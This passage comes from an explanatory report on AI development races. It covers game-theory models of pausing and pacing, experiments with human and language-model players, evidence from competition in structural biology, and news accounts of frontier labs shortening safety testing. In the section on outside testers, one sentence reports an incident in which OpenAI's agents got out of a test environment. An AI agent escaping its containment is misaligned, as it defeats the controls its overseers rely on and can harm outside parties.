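Each firm would still rather stop second, because it can gain some ground while the other stands still. This resembles the waiting game that Choi and colleagues describe, except that here each firm waits for its rival to stop rather than for its rival's test results. When news travels fast, firms have less reason to wait because there is little ground to gain. If it travels fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper bound on average by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

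All this assumes that each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm might be of a type that never stops. They call this type irrational, but a company that simply didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- When trust is low, rational firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. Stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
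- At intermediate trust, rational firms may all stop immediately, but they may also all race forever. Each is willing to stop together with its rival, and neither is willing to stop first.
- When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. If the odds are twice the minimum for high trust, it is at most 25 percent.

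When firms trust each other moderately, faster news of each other's actions can make things worse. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, either could instead wait to check that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting means a long exposure to danger, so each firm sticks to the plan. When news is fairly fast, waiting adds little danger, so each firm waits for the other and the plan fails. Very fast news solves this problem because if one firm stops first, the other responds quickly.

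In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms can stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three periods to one would therefore remove the only safe equilibrium. The 8 percent isn't a realistic threshold for AI companies, because the example assumes an extremely high hazard. But trust matters even with perfect monitoring, because being able to see a rival stop helps only if the rival might stop.

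### Keeping pace with safety research

Two assumptions in *Racing to Ruin* fit AI poorly, because a company that pauses can start again and a dangerous model may remain dangerous after its developer stops work on the next one. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider danger that persists. In this case, a firm compares its profit growth with the hazard's percentage growth, since it faces the existing hazard even if it stops. A constant hazard, however severe, can't stop such a race, and a uniformly higher hazard makes the firms race for longer because they have less to lose.

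Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), changes both assumptions and gives the firms a way to escape the danger. It adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and public institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. Firms choose any speed from zero to the maximum and can change it at any time. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms have paused. Pacing is the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up, which the paper models as advancing at exactly the threshold's speed.

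Suppose that both firms start at the threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, let a be the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress, and let b be the loss from its rival's. There are two cutoffs:

- Below a hazard of (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing. This is the extra profit growth that the two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is lower than that, either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.
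- Above a hazard of (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. A leading firm would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing, because the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up.
- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms do better if they pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

If the hazard rises with the distance above safety, the same cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

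The profit figures from the earlier illustration give a = 0.10 and b = 0.06. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 3 percent, the firms might pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, and the same 3 percent hazard would rule out racing. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. This is a second reason to fund safety research, besides the direct protection it provides.

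Between the cutoffs, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops. A firm that slows down while its rival races may lose little. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then resumes racing. It ends up with only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along, but a profit-maximizing firm would still refuse to slow down.

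Pacing also has to begin before the technology gets too far ahead of safety. If the firms are tied above the threshold, they must pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. In the illustration with a 3 percent hazard, safety progress at half speed and a 5 percent discount rate, they prefer to wait only if safety will catch up within about 6.4 years, so they can be at most 3.2 levels ahead. If they are further ahead, they race, even under the strategy that would otherwise have kept them pacing.

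The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. But AI companies can use a new model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can then race in secret. By the time its rival responds, the firm has built a lead that the rival can never close, because both are now moving at top speed.

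The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing even with a very short delay, and above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with any delay. Between the cutoffs, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay. In the same illustration, this is about 12 years when the hazard is 3 percent a year, but only about 13 months when it is 2.1 percent, just above the lower cutoff. Secrecy lasting several months is therefore most harmful where pacing is only slightly more attractive than racing. Racing remains an equilibrium with any delay if both firms expect it.

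These results give companies a selfish reason to reveal internal progress, since a firm that can show it is pacing gives its rival less reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay. The model assumes that both firms agree on where the safety threshold is. If they disagreed, each could believe that the other was racing.

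### When a loss shared by everyone deters no one

A higher hazard makes the firms more cautious in most of Fudenberg and Koh's results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion about the decision to deploy AGI. Two players compete for a prize worth V. The leader pays a cost I to deploy first, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. The system is safe with probability p. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are

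leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds $20 billion, but it would expect to lose money, compared with a world where nobody deployed, unless the prize exceeds $120 billion. Tan calls the range between these values, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region. If it cost each player $1 trillion, the lower value would still be $20 billion, but the upper one would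 rise to $1.02 trillion.

If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the loss from a catastrophe matters again, but as another reason to hurry. In the same example, a company that gave its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent would want to deploy first for a prize of any size, because the $10 billion it expected to save by making a catastrophe less likely would already cover its costs. Companies that are sincerely worried about AI can therefore be especially eager to lead.

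The risk of ruin cancels out only if someone will deploy anyway and the chance of ruin is the same whoever does it. In Tan's model, safety improves with more research time, but players compare leading with following at the moment the rival is about to deploy, so waiting brings no extra safety. A player who could keep both systems off the market by waiting would have to weigh the whole expected loss.

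This assumption separates Tan's result from Fudenberg and Koh's. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the right moment causes its rival to stop too, which ends the danger. Because the firm's decision changes the chance of disaster, the risk gives it a reason to stop. When Fudenberg and Koh introduce a rival that never stops, they get something close to Tan's result, because a firm that stops beside such a rival loses profit without avoiding any danger. Whether the threat of catastrophe deters an AI company therefore depends less on how bad the catastrophe would be than on whether the company expects its restraint to change what others do.

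A private liability, paid only by the company that deployed an unsafe system, would restore some deterrence even if rivals didn't trust each other. It would lower the leader's payoff but not the follower's, so it wouldn't cancel out. In Tan's model, a liability of 2D makes the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both players' losses. In the example, a $200 billion liability would raise the prize needed for deployment from $20 billion to $220 billion.

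Nobody could collect such a payment after a true catastrophe, so Tan suggests that companies deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan keeps the same formula, but the calculation changes because an uncertified company would lose the deposit whether or not its system was safe. In the example, a deposit of $100 billion would therefore have the same effect. Either sum is more than most developers could set aside, and Tan accepts that the full amount is impractical for the worst disasters. A smaller deposit would still narrow the range in which companies deploy at an expected loss. Sharing the prize also helps, because a follower that keeps part of it has less reason to rush.

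### What companies learn about each other's progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms watch for signs that a rival has stopped or sped up. Companies also want to know how capable a rival is, and learning this can have a different effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study that effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of their draft on races where luck affects who wins. In their model, two countries trade safety for speed, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and their capabilities are again unknown, private or public.

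Ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, which lets a weak country know that it needs to cut corners. The comparison between private and public knowledge depends on what the paper calls decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably a better performance wins. If one country's performance is ahead by k, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−mk</sup>).

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with strong hostility between the countries. In that case, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead equal to a tenth of the range between no precautions and complete safety wins about 65 percent of the time, and a lead of half that range wins about 95 percent of the time. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous only when fairly small advantages are likely to decide the race.

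When countries know each other's positions in the race, those far apart are less inclined to cut safety, but those that discover they are nearly level may cut it sharply. As luck matters more to the outcome, close rivals gain less from each cut and quickly become more careful. If each country knows only its own position, it adjusts less because it can't tell whether the race is close.

They illustrate the argument with four cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the contest was close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't respond with a race. Countries without nuclear weapons mostly accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they know they are far behind. The United States built up its long-range missiles partly because it privately, and wrongly, believed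 that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

The missile case only partly fits the theory. According to the paper, American officials learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The model suggests this discovery should have calmed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The cases also differ in many ways besides what each side knew, so they can't show that information caused the outcomes. And they involve governments, which may be much more hostile to each other than companies are.

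Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This is closer to the situation of AI companies, whose unsuccessful models may also be dangerous. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When neither country knows its capability, both contribute equally to overall safety, and hostility is at its maximum, each country chooses half the level of safety that it would if only the winner's safety counted, unless the danger is low enough for both to take every precaution.

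A company's safety disclosures can also reveal its progress. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it helped defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can prove a danger exists and a rival that treats the proof as a sign of the laboratory's progress. The rival takes the danger seriously, which makes speeding up less attractive, but it may also fear falling behind. If that fear is strong enough, the rival sometimes speeds up in response to a warning.

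Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a rival responds to a warning by speeding up, so they keep quiet more often. Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Up to a point, doubling the total benefit that a laboratory gets from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the share that the rival answers by speeding up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. A regulator who only counted warnings and checked their accuracy would miss this increase.

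Ding shows that voluntary warnings still lower the total risk on average, even when they provoke a race, if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will warn only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce that chance by more than the rival's acceleration raises it. The lower risk is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy, since it might then warn even when the rival's response does more harm than the defenders can prevent. In the model, offering confidential reports to defenders as an alternative to public warnings makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public one.

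Transparency is therefore most likely to lower risk when it shows that a company is holding back and its rivals would do the same once they were sure of it. Prompt news of a pause, or of a return to racing, helps in most of these models, although moderately fast news can undermine a joint stop when trust is weak. News about capability is more likely to raise risk when the companies are close together, a company with a small lead is likely to win, and the winner takes much of the prize. Tan likewise expects monitoring to calm a race while rivals are far from deployment but to set off a sprint when one learns that the other is almost ready. An inspector could reduce this danger by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close its next model is to completion.

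## Experiments on how people respond to a rival's risk-taking

The formal race models describe how a company that calculates its payoffs correctly should respond when a rival speeds up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They paired volunteers online and had them choose, round after round, between a safe and an unsafe way of developing a technology.

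The experiment did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. One was that players would be more careful when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time in both cases. Another was that players' choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced, but those choices did not. The result relevant to the race effect came from a later, exploratory analysis, in which players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their rival had done so.

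### The rules of the game

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which advanced their company one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

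The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Playing Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in each round than playing Safe, whatever the rival did. Against a rival who played Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. Against a rival who played Unsafe, the figures were 0.6 and 2.

At the end of the race, only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing all their earnings from it. For a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, the probability of this loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Playing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that probability. The table applies the researchers' formulas to players who make the same move in every round.

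| One player's expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| It plays Unsafe, rival plays Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| It plays Safe, rival plays Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would earn on average more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. At 90 percent, Unsafe play almost disappears from the model when earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, but real players still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

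The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing their first results. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may explain this rate, but so may differences between the players. The researchers recruited this group later, and 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, and that account for the links between paired players.

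### What the odds ratio means

The main regressions estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move vary with what has happened so far, using 2,888 decisions made from the second round onward by 338 participants in 172 pairs. When a player's own last move was Safe and the race was roughly level, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (e<sup>0.640</sup>, where 0.640 is the regression coefficient). The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.8 for this ratio.

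Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds 1.9 times as high don't make an Unsafe reply 1.9 times as likely. They would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 20 percent to about 32 percent, from 50 percent to about 65 percent, or from 80 percent to about 88 percent.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each Unsafe move adds about 6.7 percentage points to the risk that a winner loses everything. Raising the chance of one such move from 50 to 65 percent therefore adds only about one percentage point to that risk, although the effect could build up if the players kept responding to each other's moves.

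The ratio also doesn't show that the rival's move caused the player's reply. An aggressive player may provoke a rival into playing Unsafe and then play Unsafe again out of temperament. The data would link that second Unsafe move to the rival's even if the player had ignored the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates are associations. When they added each player's first move to the regression as a rough measure of temperament, the coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.607.

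The choice of statistical model matters more. A simpler regression, which averages over the player's own last move, gives a coefficient of 0.863, or odds about 2.4 times as high. The preregistered type of model gives 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This type of model accounts for each pair's own tendency to play Unsafe, which makes it less likely that a reckless pair is counted as two players reacting to each other. It may also remove some of the real effect, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe moves will look like a reckless pair. The evidence that players respond to their rival is fairly consistent in direction, but the size of the response is uncertain.

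Some of the copying may also come from the game's rules. A player who finishes behind keeps all earnings from the rounds, no matter how often they played Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Unsafe. Someone who also plays Unsafe from the start ties for first place and expects about 7 points. Someone who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, faces no risk and expects 16.6 points. After that one Safe move, copying the rival's Unsafe moves is the cautious choice. An AI developer in second place has no such protection, since its model can cause harm whether or not another company's model is better.

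### Whether falling behind makes players reckless

The evidence that players respond to falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes, is weaker than the evidence that they respond to their rival's last move. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 21 percent lower for each step they were ahead, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). When the regression includes the player's first move, the figure is 26 percent and barely significant (p = 0.048).

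The pattern reverses after a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe. Players who were further ahead were then more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of being ahead is hard to separate from temperament in this game, because players can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Some leaders will therefore choose Unsafe again because they are inclined to take risks, not because they are ahead.

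Every participant had a rival, so the experiment didn't measure how much risk people would take without one. Like the example of Company B, it only compares different points in a race.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), which reports a version of the experiment with AI players. The team had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself, and compared 60 sequences of moves per model with those of 340 people.

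They also trained a separate program for each group to predict a player's next move from five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table gives the share of the program's predictions that came from the rival's last move.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
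|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano took almost exactly as many risks as the average person, but its rival's last move only weakly predicted the model's next one. A model can therefore match the average human level of risk-taking without reproducing the response to a rival that would make a race dangerous.

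The weights are easy to misread. The rival's last move was the most useful clue to what people did, but the program still predicted their moves with a balanced accuracy of only 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 5's 43 percent weight is misleading because the model almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its copy did the same, so their moves matched even though neither needed to react to the other.

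People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Some models responded to the maximum risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent.

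A short instruction could outweigh all of this. When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, neither of the two models tested played Unsafe steadily more or less often as the number of rivals grew. The formal models differ on how many rivals is most dangerous, but these races are a poor test of that question because the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

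It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table. Their results are a reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in studies of AI races. They add little to the evidence on how people respond to rivals, since the human data come from the original experiment. Pham and colleagues got nearly identical coefficients when they reran the original regression on those data. This confirms the original calculations, but replicating the finding would require new data.

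### A real race among scientists

Structural biology offers evidence from a competition with real careers at stake. Researchers in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Hill and Stein asked whether this race for credit makes the work worse. The field suits the question because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how much detail the experimental data can show.

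Hill and Stein's main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first in the archive for its protein. They estimated how much scientific attention each structure would attract from facts researchers knew in advance, such as the protein's organism and the number of existing papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of expected attention with those at the 10th. Among ordinary university and industry teams, the more promising structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, up from about 6 percent. Teams also finished these structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

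Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the quality gap. Adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but those measures miss some kinds of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used structural-genomics consortia as a comparison group, because they had less reason to race. These publicly funded groups are meant to map a wide range of proteins, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other teams. If promising proteins are harder, the consortia should find them harder too.

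The consortia's work was also worse on promising proteins, but the decline was much smaller. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two declines to competition. By this measure, competition made teams finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered their quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that hidden difficulty affects both groups equally. It may understate the effect, because the consortia probably cared a little about being first.

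In a more direct comparison, teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were of essentially the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of what researchers feared, since a team may rush because it wrongly suspects it has a competitor, or work calmly because it doesn't know about one. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This supports their explanation if competition is the only reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to prove.

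They also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some were randomly assigned to read that there was less than a 10 percent chance that another team was doing very similar work, and others that the chance was more than 90 percent. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish, and the second expected to take 11.

The researchers who expected competition also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six kinds of quality control. Their scores for repeating key experiments and running additional ones were 5 to 10 percent lower. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that competition shortened planned work in every field surveyed and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. Because Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, the difference in answers must come from the expected competition. But the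 projects were imaginary, and only about one in ten of the people contacted took part.

The structural biologists planned to cut their time by about a third but to drop a much smaller share of their checks. They may have intended to work harder or to give up less important things. This is another reason to treat shorter testing at an AI company as weak evidence that the company is taking less care.

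### What carries over to AI companies

These studies make it more believable that a company would hurry because of a rival, and somewhat more believable that it would be less careful, but they can't be used to estimate the size of either effect. The 1.9 figure is especially unsuitable for estimating any developer's risk because it comes from an unplanned analysis of a short game played for small sums, and a different model of the same data gives 1.3.

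Players in the game risked only their own money. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a company has less selfish reason to hold back than a player did, and a rival's advance might sway it more easily. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would refuse to endanger strangers. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more. The protein data are closer to the AI case in this respect, because much of the harm from a rushed structure falls on other scientists who need to use it.

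Hill and Stein's subjects also resemble AI developers more than the online players do. They are experts who work in teams on long projects, and bad work hurts their reputations, but competition still seems to have made their work worse. A company's decision to release a model involves more people, including safety staff, lawyers and executives. Their involvement could dampen a hasty reaction, or strengthen it if the executives are the ones who most fear losing customers.

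The biggest difference is whether mistakes can be repaired. Other researchers later deposited better structures for many rushed proteins, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Releasing a better AI model the next year, by contrast, could not undo a pandemic that a rushed model had helped to start.

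None of the studies observed a race effect between AI companies. The biologists mostly feared competitors they couldn't see. The players saw their rivals' moves, but those moves weren't random. A better experiment would have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, let some participants develop their technology alone, and have a bystander bear the loss from any setback.

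## What AI developers have done when rivals moved

The experiments and the protein data do not establish how AI companies behave. To find a race effect in the companies' record, an investigator needs to know when a rival moved and that a company then changed its planned testing, safeguards or release date. The investigator also needs evidence that the rival's move caused the change, such as a memo that gives the reason, an account from someone involved in the decision, or a comparison with a similar company that had no cause to fear the rival.

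News reports usually give only the order of events, which is weak evidence that one company was reacting to another. When several companies each release a few models a year, almost any release comes within weeks of a rival's. A large model also takes months to build, so a company that releases one two weeks after a competitor must have planned most of the work long before. The competitor's release can have changed only the date or the last stretch of testing. In the example of Company B, an investigator would need to know about the eight-week plan that its managers abandoned, because the release date alone would not show that B had reacted to a rival.

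Companies can also change course at the same time without reacting to one another. If better training methods make every developer's models good at hacking in the same spring, several developers may tighten their safeguards that summer, each because of its own test results. A rival's announcement may also coincide with a company's own accident, a shortage of computing power or an approaching sale of shares. Causes like these may explain why a company hurries or pauses, even when it seems to be racing a rival or following a rival's good example.

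### Shorter testing and earlier releases at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

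OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts may be true. Automation speeds up the tests a company already plans to run, but it is less clear that it can replace weeks of people trying things nobody has listed. A discovery two months into testing sounds more like the result of that exploration.

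The Financial Times attributed the cut to pressure to release quickly and stay competitive. Its evidence about motive comes from people close to the testing, which is more than most cases offer, but it doesn't connect the cut to any particular release by a rival. The comparison with GPT-4 also spans two years in which OpenAI began to release models much more often. A company that releases several large models a year can't spend six months testing each one, whatever its rivals do. Competition may be the reason for the busier schedule, but the newspaper's report doesn't establish that.

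Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had drawn a more specific connection three months earlier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason about as well as the best model OpenAI then sold. A week later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, within days, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. A company's next release may have nothing to do with a rival's, even when its chief executive says the rival has changed the schedule.

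OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 comes closer to the standard. Google released its Gemini 3 model on November 18. On December 1, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal, Altman declared a code red in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the release up from later in the month to answer Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

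Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. If the release was originally planned for late December, any speedup due to Google's release was less than three weeks. Simo did not deny that OpenAI had shifted staff and computing power in response to its competitors. The evidence for that response includes the date of Google's release, an internal OpenAI memo, and a change of plan that several people described to journalists.

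The reports describe no change in safety. They were about timing and quality rather than tests for dangerous abilities, and the employees who asked for a delay reportedly wanted a better product. The episode is good evidence that a rival's release can redirect a frontier developer within two weeks, and fair evidence that it can bring a release date forward. It can't be counted as a case of a developer accepting more danger, except in the limited sense that the public got the model somewhat sooner.

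### What outside testers described in July 2026

Complaints about testing time came up again the next year. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers did not name the developers or the models, and the article includes no reply from any developer about testing time. These figures do not continue the ones from 2025, when the drop was from months to days at one company.

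Testers also get less done than the number of days suggests. They often share one connection to the model, and the developer caps how much they can use it. A group with ten days of access may spend much of that time waiting. Tests of advanced hacking need more computing power than earlier tests, and realistic ones are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a developer had asked for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

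Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios he attributes short testing windows, restricted access and costly tests to the voluntary nature of outside testing. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Competition may also contribute. Because access is voluntary, a developer can cut an outsider's time from weeks to days without breaking a rule, and pressure from rivals may explain why it wants to. But a developer with no rivals might also prefer to release sooner, and the testers' accounts don't show which reason applies.

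The time between the end of training and release is also a poor measure of caution because it doesn't show whether competition has led a company to rush the security of its research computers. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Such harm had just occurred in the Hugging Face incident, which began when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

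### How rivals responded to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 could have led rivals to speed up or to become more careful. As in Ding's model, a rival might have sped up because the warning revealed Anthropic's progress in building a system that could find flaws unnoticed for almost two decades. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and a rival might have followed that example.

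Amodei saw other developers move toward caution on public policy. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers come around to positions it had held for years. He was not writing about how they tested or released their models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits the Mythos announcement with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A company that became more cautious after April might therefore have been responding to the administration rather than to its rivals.

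OpenAI took its first comparable step four months later. On August 7, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It expanded its tests, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

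OpenAI said that its own evaluations had produced the finding and that its safety framework already required the response, although this looks like a rival following Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's longer account of August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), again cited those evaluations, along with the company's own security incident and rapid progress in its research, and did not mention Anthropic. A simple explanation is that both companies' models became dangerously good at hacking within a few months of each other because the methods that produce such abilities had advanced across the industry.

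Anthropic's restriction also did not become a lasting rule that such models stay out of general use. On June 9, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was opening a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than five weeks after announcing that it would slow down. It is just as hard to establish whether Mythos led OpenAI to release Astra sooner, because a company that sped up in response to a rival's safety warning would have little reason to say so.

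### The staff statement and OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement.

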